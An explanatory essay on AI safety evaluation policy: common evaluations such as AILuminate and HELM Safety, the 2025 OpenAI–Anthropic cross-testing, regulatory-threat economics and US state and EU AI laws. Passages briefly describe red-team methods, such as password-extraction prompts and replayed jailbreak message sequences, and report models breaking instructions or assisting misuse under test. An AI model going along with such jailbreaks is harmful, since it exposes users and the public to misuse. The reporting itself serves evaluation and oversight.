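# Why AI developers might accept common evaluations, and what holds them back

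## What a common evaluation is and which AI developers take part

A common evaluation is a test that one body runs on competing developers' AI models, using the same protocol for each, so that anyone can compare the results. The developers in question train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. The leading American companies test their own models and publish the results. Each picks its own tests, so a customer or legislator comparing two reports often can't tell which model did better. Independent tests do not always confirm what developers report, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field.

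Outsiders test the models too, mostly on terms the developers set. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Miles Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

### Evaluation, protocol, common evaluation, audit

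*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. In a simple example from OpenAI, a tester hides a password in a model's instructions, sends messages designed to get the model to reveal it, and counts how often the model refuses.

A protocol is the set of fixed rules for a test, covering the tasks, the version of the model, the tools and effort allowed, the scoring and the reporting. Under the protocol of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, a chatbot answers 12,000 hidden prompts, one at a time with no follow-up, and a panel of other language models judges each answer. Two testers who chose different settings could publish different scores for the same model. For example, when OpenAI (2025) tried to "jailbreak" Anthropic's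 Claude models, or talk them past their safeguards, the models resisted better in one scenario with their step-by-step reasoning switched off than with it on.

HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks from Stanford, is an example of a common evaluation. Stanford HAI publishes HELM Safety scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers on one scale.

An audit is a third-party check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that six US companies promised, in the White House accord of September 29, 2026, to hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether their internal controls work. A committee of each company's board would read the reports. Such an audit could find that all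 six companies' controls work without letting anyone rank their models, because the controls may differ from one company to the next.

### Three degrees of acceptance

A developer can accept three degrees of outside testing. In *public testing*, outsiders test the product that anyone can buy or download. With *private access*, the developer lets a chosen assessor use a model before the public can, sometimes with safeguards removed. Under a *common protocol*, the developer submits to the same test as its rivals, and the tester publishes comparable results.

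Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Testers ordinarily don't need anyone's permission for this, and neither do groups that rank companies on what they disclose. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own flagship models. The Stanford team wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Outsiders see the product only after release, with its filters on, in whatever version the company is serving, which limits what they can learn.

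Private access requires the developer's consent because nobody else has the model. Developers usually grant it through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Private access can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which found safety problems that the developers then addressed before launch.

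A common protocol needs developers' consent because outsiders can't keep a commercial system fixed. A university team can send the same questions to five public chatbots without asking anybody, but the scores are comparable only up to a point, and only while the systems stay the same. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines a "system under test" as one fixed configuration, including the developer's standing instructions to the model and the setting that controls how random its answers are. If any of these change, it counts as a different system. Outsiders can't even see most of these settings in a commercial product. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the test, therefore sets conditions that only a developer can meet. The system a company advertises must match the one that took the test, the company may not tune it to refuse the test's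 topics selectively, and it may have to file periodic declarations that it complies. A company that breaches these conditions can be permanently banned.

An evaluation can also limit how rivals use published scores. Entrants in the generative AI evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency, must accept that the agency may name and rank them. They may not use one another's names in comparative advertising without written permission.

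### Why climate scientists do this and companies mostly don't

Climate science has had a common evaluation, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), since 1995. Research centres around the world run the same experiments on their own climate models and put the output in a public archive. One experiment raises carbon dioxide by one per cent a year from its pre-industrial level, and another quadruples it all at once. Since every centre applies the same change, differences in the resulting warming come largely from the models.

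Taking part can embarrass a centre. In the sixth round, several models showed more warming than other evidence supports, and everybody could see which ones. But the centres are mostly publicly funded, have no customers to lose to a better model, and reveal few secrets by sharing their output. A centre that stayed out would also lose its place in the literature that the UN's climate assessments draw on.

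An AI developer sells access to the system being tested. A competitor can use a poor grade in its sales pitch, and a good grade may show competitors how far ahead the developer is. Curiosity and scientific duty probably won't outweigh those risks, at least for a company's most valuable models. NIST says vendors would join ARIA, another of its evaluations, to get vital information about their own technology. That information has some value for a small firm, but a company with a large testing staff can produce much of it without rivals or customers seeing the results, so it needs another reason to accept a common protocol.

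### Who takes part

The table gives the position in December 2026. AILuminate's grades run from Poor through Fair, Good and Very Good to Excellent.

| Developer | Public testing | Private access (government agreements aside) | Common protocol: named AILuminate grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HELM Safety, AILuminate | Relaxed safeguards for Anthropic's testers in 2025; promised an auditor in 2026 | Good (GPT-4o) |
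| Anthropic | HELM Safety, AILuminate | Relaxed safeguards for OpenAI's testers in 2025; promised an auditor in 2026 | Very Good (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | HELM Safety, AILuminate | Promised an auditor in 2026 | Good (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Meta | HELM Safety, AILuminate | Promised an auditor in 2026 | Good (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| xAI (SpaceX) | HELM Safety | Promised an auditor in 2026 | None for Grok 3: on the opt-out list |
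| Microsoft | AILuminate | Did not sign the White House accord | Very Good (Phi 3.5 MoE) |
| Leading Chinese developers | HELM Safety (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi) | Did not sign the White House accord | None for Tencent's Hunyuan: on the opt-out list |

The private-access column leaves out the agreements under which OpenAI, Anthropic and others let government institutes test models early. The table includes five of the accord's six signatories. The sixth is the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

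Every developer in the table undergoes public testing, whether or not it wants to. The grades in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because they are for 2024 models that the companies have long since replaced.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum could be a natural host for a better common evaluation, but so far it has mainly published guidance on evaluation methods rather than scoring its members' models side by side.

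### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the filters that operate outside the model so that the tests could run.

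Each company's models did worse than the other's on some tests. In OpenAI's tests for hallucination (stating made-up facts), the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made up more. The Claude models were also worse than those two at resisting jailbreaks. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing to go along with misuse, including requests for detailed drug-making instructions. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly.

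This was a swap of tests without a common protocol. OpenAI said it was not making an exact comparison, because each company knows its own models better and has different access to them. In one test, for example, OpenAI used sequences of messages that human testers had developed by trial and error to make particular models break their instructions. It replayed these sequences word for word to other models. The Claude models did better than o3 on this test. OpenAI had expected this because its testers had aimed the messages at OpenAI's own models, and nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses in the same way.

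The two companies shared results, sample transcripts and somewhat freer access than an ordinary customer gets. They did not share unreleased models, and OpenAI used the Claude models through a public API, so it never held the models' files. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings came out, so the unfavourable results concerned models it was already replacing. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use. OpenAI concluded that more standardisation would make a repeat easier, and named the American and British government institutes as examples of bodies that could help.

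### AILuminate

AILuminate comes closer to a common evaluation. MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project for measuring the speed of AI hardware and software, developed it in a working group open to anyone. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not xAI, among the organisations whose people have taken part.

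The official test has 1,000 prompts for each of twelve hazards, which range from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and unqualified medical advice. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom ask directly while others use simple tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. The judging models flag answers that break the rules, and MLCommons compares the number of violations with that of a reference system, a composite of two of the safest small open models. A system earns Good if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and Very Good if it produces fewer than half as many. Excellent requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of answers. In the English results on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, no system reached Excellent, and an older open model included as a control got Poor.

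MLCommons first chose the companies of greatest public interest and then worked with them to pick the models. It later announced a benchmarking policy meant to balance giving developers advance notice and a practice test against keeping results current. Companies can also stay out. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that met the requirements but have no grade because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Nvidia is on that list even though the AILuminate paper's first author works there, so helping to write a test evidently doesn't commit a company to taking it.

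Participants disclose very little, because MLCommons sends prompts to their models and records the answers without asking for code or other intellectual property. It keeps the official prompts and the judging models secret, even from the developers, who learn their grades but not which items they failed. The public gets an overall grade, a grade for each hazard and a sample of practice prompts.

Developers can also take an online practice test, which uses the same secret judges as the official test and about half as many prompts. It closely predicts the official result, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish the practice results. A company could therefore learn its likely grade in private, then use the opt-out to ask MLCommons to leave it off the list. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has done this, but because it is possible, the published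 grades may be a selection that makes the field look better than it is.

The test's bigger weakness is that it includes no long conversations or expert attackers. MLCommons has drafted a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, and Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system scores worse under attack than in normal use, some by a full grade or more. But MLCommons confines that draft to open-weight models, those whose files anyone can download, and withholds their names. It says this is its policy for any benchmark still in development, which is reasonable. For now, though, the grades published with models' names cover only the conditions in which models do well.

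### When a developer joins

In both cases the companies took part on terms that cost them little. OpenAI and Anthropic exposed models already on sale, and AILuminate asks for nothing but answers and reports broad grades. That fits a simple decision rule. A developer joins a common evaluation when

*expected gains in law + liability + sales + standing > cost of testing + exposure cost + (chance of a bad result × the loss it would bring)*

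The gain in law is lighter or better-designed rules than the developer would otherwise face. The gain in liability is how much test results help the developer in a lawsuit, minus how much they help the other side. The gain in sales is business customers who choose a tested model over an untested one, and the gain in standing is being believed in arguments about policy. The burden of testing is mainly staff time, computing power and delay. Exposure is whatever the developer loses when a test or its published result reveals something useful to rivals.

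Every term measures the difference between joining and staying out, and most of them depend on what rivals do. A good grade brings in fewer sales if no competitor has a grade to compare it with. Once all the main competitors have published their grades, not having one may start to count against a company.

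## How the threat of a law can produce voluntary testing

A company can gain from joining a common evaluation before any law exists if doing so changes the law it will face later. The regulatory shadow is the effect of a possible future law on what companies do voluntarily now. Economists have mostly studied it in pollution, where companies have often promised to cut emissions while legislators debated whether to require cuts. The same reasoning applies to AI testing, except that a test only measures harm, whereas cutting pollution removes some of the harm people complained about.

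### Three aims

Companies that volunteer in the shadow of a law may want quite different things. *Forestalling* a law means acting first, so that legislators drop the subject. *Shaping* a law means accepting that one will probably pass and trying to influence what it requires, for instance by running a test that legislators can copy. *Replacing* laws means getting a milder one in place of stricter ones. An AI company facing different rules in several American states might ask Congress for a single national rule that overrides them, which lawyers call preemption. (Economists often use "preempt" for forestalling, which causes some confusion.)

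Each aim leads to a different kind of testing. A company that wants to forestall a law needs tests that are quick, visible and as inexpensive as legislators will tolerate. It loses its reason to continue them once the threat passes. A company that wants to shape a law hopes its own methods will become the legal standard, so it has reason to write a proper protocol and publish it. A company that wants a milder law will campaign for legislation, and can point to its voluntary tests as proof that a light rule would be enough. A company's behavior after a bill fails is therefore one of the better clues to its aim.

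### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting voluntary testing rests on three premises:

1. Legislators are likely enough to pass a law that companies take the prospect seriously.
2. The law would cost companies more than a voluntary programme.
3. Volunteering makes the law less likely, or milder.

There are decent objections to all of them.

Legislators introduce far more bills than they pass, and companies know it. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) looked at programmes in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that meet certain environmental goals. Such programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax infeasible. If so, a voluntary programme can be a sign that the threat has already failed, and it would be a mistake to infer from it that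 companies feared a law. Companies may also volunteer for reasons unrelated to law. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions the possibility that pollution results from inefficient production, so that cutting it saves money.

The usual cost argument for a voluntary programme is that companies can choose the cheapest way to meet the goal. But a law also binds competitors, so a developer that already tests its models heavily might lose little from a mandate while its rivals' costs rise. That developer would have no financial reason to join a voluntary programme to prevent the law.

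The premise that volunteering reduces the threat is probably the weakest. A developer that has taken a common test can hardly tell legislators that such a test is impossible. Innes and Sam (2008) also raise the possibility that volunteering spurs tighter standards, which a company may welcome because they raise its rivals' costs. The government does not always reward volunteers, either. Innes and Sam quote the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describing participation in one voluntary programme as "enforcement neutral", meaning that volunteers got no relief from inspections and those who stayed out got no extra attention. The agency's later Performance Track programme did offer rewards that are worth having even if volunteering does nothing to stop a law, including less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits.

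### Two economic models

In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled a bargain between a regulator and a polluter. If the two sides fail to agree, the legislature will impose a law with some known probability. The polluter will therefore accept an agreement that costs it less than the cost of the law multiplied by that probability. The regulator will accept one that does at least as much good as it would expect from leaving the matter to the legislature.

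Segerson and Miceli show that with a single polluter, some agreement always suits both sides, because the voluntary route saves money that they can share. The polluter generally agrees to clean up more when the law is more likely, because its alternative to an agreement is then worse. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level of clean-up that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed. An agreement is harder to reach with several polluters because each may leave the work to the others, so the rest of this argument treats the industry as one actor.

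*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that acts on its own, without striking a bargain. Its opponents are consumers, who bear the costs of organising, learning about the issue and lobbying if they want a law. Suppose the law would be worth 10 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 6, so they would campaign. If the industry voluntarily provides half of what they want, the law would be worth only 5 more to them, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign. The industry can therefore avoid the law by doing much less than it would have required.

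Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where membership grew. That supports the model, but members of these groups can also boycott companies or complain to a plant's manager, and the proxy can't fully separate those pressures from the fear of a law.

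### A worked example

Suppose a mandatory testing law would cost the AI industry $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing. The expected cost of doing nothing is then $40 million. If a voluntary testing programme would reduce the chance to 15%, the expected cost of the law would fall to $15 million. The industry would therefore save money by volunteering if the programme cost less than $25 million. With a $20 million programme, for example, the total expected cost would be $35 million.

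The general rule is that volunteering pays if

*cost of programme < (chance of law without it − chance with it) × cost of law*

With a weaker threat, the law might have a 20% chance of passing, and volunteering might reduce that to 10%. The same programme would then bring the total expected cost to 30 (20 for the programme and 10 for the law), compared with 20 for doing nothing. The industry would spend at most 10 on volunteering.

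| Chance of a law without the programme | Chance with it | Most the industry would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 |
| 40% | 15% | 25 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 |

If a law is unlikely, companies will still offer something, but only what takes little effort, such as a statement of principles or a test they already run. The top row is the case in Segerson and Miceli's model, where an agreement removes the threat altogether. In the bottom row, legislators have more or less made up their minds, and the industry will do almost nothing to change the odds. An industry's effort depends on how far volunteering changes the chance of a law, so an industry acting alone may do most when the outcome is still open.

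The same arithmetic applies to the other two aims. If volunteering leaves the chance of a law at 40% but reduces its cost from 100 to 60, the industry's expected cost falls from 40 to 24. That saves 16, so a programme costing 20 is not worth it. If Congress offers a mild law that would certainly cost 30 and would rule out the strict one, the industry should take it, because 30 is less than the strict law's expected cost of 40. If the strict law had only a 20% chance, its expected cost would be 20, and the industry should refuse the mild one. So companies may ask for regulation because they expect something worse.

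Unlike cutting pollution, testing might reveal something alarming and make a law more likely. Suppose an alarming result would raise the chance of a law to 60%, and any other result would lower it to 15%. If the chance of an alarming result is one in five, the average chance of a law is 24%, the total cost is 44, and the programme now costs more than it saves. It breaks even when the chance of an alarming result is one in nine. Companies that reason this way will prefer tests whose results they can predict, which are usually the least informative.

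### Video-game ratings

American video-game ratings are a very clear case of an industry adopting a common label under threat of legislation. In December 1993 Senator Joseph Lieberman held a hearing on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*. According to Mental Floss' *‘Finish Him!’*, Lieberman would have preferred a ban but recognised that it would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He and Senator Herb Kohl instead sponsored a bill that, according to Superjump Magazine's *An Explosive Showdown*, would have created an independent rating council if the industry failed to act. The companies therefore knew exactly what they had to do to avoid the law.

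Seven months later, the game makers had mostly worked out a rating system. Supermarket News' *Rating system gets 2 senators' votes* reports that 12 manufacturers, including Sega and Nintendo, had formed a trade association, which presented its plan at a hearing on July 29, 1994. A three-person board would look at storyboards or videotapes of each game and place it in one of five age categories, from Early Childhood to Adults Only. Short phrases on the box would warn of violence, sexual themes, profanity or things like gambling. The board would start work in September, for games due in shops in mid-November. Lieberman said the senators would drop their bills once the ratings were in place.

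The idea of ratings predated the threat of a law. Sega had introduced its own labels in August 1993, and *The Ratings Game, Part 3*, a history of the affair, says parts of the industry had been working towards a shared system for months before the senators took up the issue. The hearings probably made the companies move faster and settle on one scheme, since Sega agreed to convert its existing ratings to the new system. It's hard to say more from one industry with no comparison group.

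Even under this pressure the industry did not fully unite. The Software Publishers Association, which represented makers of computer games, announced a separate system based on questionnaires that developers would fill in themselves. A representative told Supermarket News that its members did not want to submit their products to an organisation controlled by companies with competing platforms. A Wal-Mart manager complained that the same game could end up with two different ratings. An aide to Lieberman said the larger group had 60% to 80% of the game business and the software publishers had 6%. The holdouts were therefore small, but their objection was reasonable, since a company has good reason to care who tests its products.

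The games industry also had an easy task. Parents can use a "Mature" label to see who a game is for, and the label doesn't imply that the game is badly made, whereas a grade of Poor on an AI safety test criticizes the product. The senators could check that the industry had kept its promise by looking at a game's box in a shop.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, was much harder to check. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched it in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash writes in a National Academies chapter that trade associations impose codes like this only in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy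 or lacking self-control.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. One code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report.

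King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that plants must file with the EPA, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size, separately for each branch of the industry and each year, and scored the plant by how far it was above or below the prediction. This let them compare a large fibre plant, for example, with other large fibre plants.

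The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that stayed out. They also polluted more for their size and type of business, as one would expect if companies with the most to fear joined for protection. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler regressions members improved more slowly, but when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they did not claim that the programme did harm.

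Members in the study may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members and so looked dirtier than they were. The study also measured only toxic releases, while some of the codes covered other matters, such as emergency planning and worker safety. Still, the public worried mainly about releases, and a successful programme would probably have reduced them.

This finding and that of Maxwell and colleagues, who found that a greater threat of regulation reduced toxic releases, can both be true. Total emissions in King and Lenox's data, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox credited the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Outside pressure seems to have reduced emissions across the industry, and belonging to the programme led to no further reduction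 that King and Lenox could detect.

They blame the lack of penalties. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. There were no outside checks either, so a company could join and look like the other members without changing how it operated.

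King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. Joseph Rees had earlier credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Twice it gave its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator was not the only difference.

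By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, the Duke Chronicle reports. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

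In AI testing, the main thing to watch for is therefore companies promising what they would have done anyway. A pledge to "test for serious risks" resembles the waste code, since each company decides what counts. A common protocol with published results is closer to the emissions data, which let outsiders find out that the programme wasn't working.

### Which promises companies keep

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep their promises to police themselves. They studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. They examined whether facilities that made such promises then improved their compliance.

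Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance, the ones a regulator would most like to reform, were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

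The finding about explicit threats is in tension with Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a greater threat generally leads the polluter to make more effort. Both could be right if a threat makes more companies sign up, but many of the extra ones only want to satisfy whoever is threatening them. The models assume that companies do what they agree to do. Short and Toffel studied sanctions under a law already in force, and a senator's warning to a whole industry about a future bill may not have the same effect on the people who have to carry out the promise.

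Close surveillance requires someone with the legal power to inspect. The facilities in this study were subject to the Clean Air Act throughout. An AI developer that volunteers for testing to avoid a law may also be avoiding the inspections that would make its promise credible.

### When a weak law lowers safety

So far, this section has treated a law as something companies want to avoid. If a weakened version passes, it might seem better than no law, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how it could make products less safe.

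The economic model has two companies. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model and makes it safe to some level. A specialist, such as a firm that makes medical software, then adapts the model and can add more safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount added.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it equally. Without a law, the developer invests 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50. Each company earns a profit of 0.1875 (half of 0.50, minus 0.25 squared).

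Now suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. Before the law, the specialist would have added 0.25 regardless of what the developer did, so any cut by the developer made the product less safe and reduced both companies' revenue. Under the law, the specialist has to make up any shortfall. The developer can therefore invest nothing, leave the specialist to supply all 0.49, and raise its own profit to 0.245. The specialist's profit falls to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

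With an equal split, any legal minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety in this way. A minimum of 0.38 lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.38. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate their shares in an example with a minimum of 0.49, the developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, but the product's safety is still 0.49. They prove that for any division of revenue in which both companies get something, some minimum just below the unregulated level reduces safety. The effect also appeared when they simulated 49,686 games in which companies chose performance as well as safety.

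The result is different when the law binds both companies. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked this outcome without a law, but neither could trust the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation. If it does, it seriously weakens the premise that companies always want to avoid a law.

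How far this applies to real AI companies depends on the model's assumptions. The law in the model is already in force, with penalties strict enough that nobody breaks it, so the model doesn't show that a weak *threat* of a law reduces safety. The model also has only one general-purpose developer, whereas a real specialist could switch to a competitor whose AI system needed less work. Finally, it assumes the specialist can fix the safety problems the developer leaves behind, which is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but much less so for an AI system that can help design a weapon.

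If the assumptions roughly hold, a developer trying to shape a law has a reason to want it to place the duties on the businesses that use the developer's models. Those businesses would then need to know how much safety work the developer had left to them. In the theoretical model, the specialist sees this exactly before deciding what to add. A hospital buying an AI system usually can't see it, and a common evaluation is one way it could find out.

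## Did the threat of a law move AI developers from 2023 to 2026?

If AI developers volunteer for testing mainly to avoid or soften a law, they should offer more when a law looks likely and less once the threat has passed. The offer should demand less of them than the bill they are worried about. They should also want something in return, such as protection from lawsuits or state laws. However, a developer that is simply worried about its own models might also want a single national rule, so a request for such protection is weaker evidence of this motive than it looks.

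Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called these commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Congress has not written such obligations into law, and the laws that developers had most reason to worry about came from US states and the European Union.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California came close to passing a strict law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were complying. For a first violation that caused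 harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

Developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. xAI's Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including a narrower state power to act before harm occurred. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

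The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024. The next day the US testing centre, a Commerce Department body then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let it test their models before release. The timing fits the threat explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned the talks about a month earlier. Anthropic had also told the governor that the bill was probably a good idea, which a company trying to stop a bill doesn't usually do.

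Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. Neither company cancelled its agreement with the testing centre afterwards. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which companies volunteer to defeat a bill and stop once it fails. But the threat of a law did not fully disappear, because Newsom promised to work on another bill and Wiener soon introduced one.

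That bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law leaves out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 had included annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

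Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few weeks before Newsom signed it. In August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to have California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a federal agreement, so its voluntary testing would have spared it new duties under state law. California did not adopt this general approach, although SB 53 does allow the state to recognise an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

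Most of the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so SB 53 largely required them to keep doing so. This was about as good a result as a company trying to shape the law could have hoped for. Legislating this way is also defensible. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

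### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten version takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

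Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). It too takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

| Bill | Outcome | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Annual audit from 2026 |
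| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No annual audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Annual audit from 2028 |

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later praised all three laws that passed. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that states could create a national standard in practice by passing laws that mirror one another, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Lehane listed independent audits among the core elements that states should adopt, along with published risk assessments and incident reports.

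This support had limits. Lehane warned states about "policy creep" and a patchwork of differing laws, and argued that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. So OpenAI was endorsing existing laws while arguing against stricter ones. This would make sense for a company that no longer expects to avoid regulation and wants to keep it uniform. It also fits the reasonable view that the federal government has better testers than state governments.

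None of these laws requires developers to use the same test. Under the state laws, each company writes its own framework, so even the Illinois audits won't let anyone compare models. Even if the threat of such a law worked perfectly, it would give developers a reason to accept audits but little reason to accept a common protocol.

### The European code

In Europe, the law came before the voluntary promise. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a common evaluation, but the Act does not specify the protocols.

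The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills some of the gap until formal standards exist. Its safety chapter commits signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The results go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

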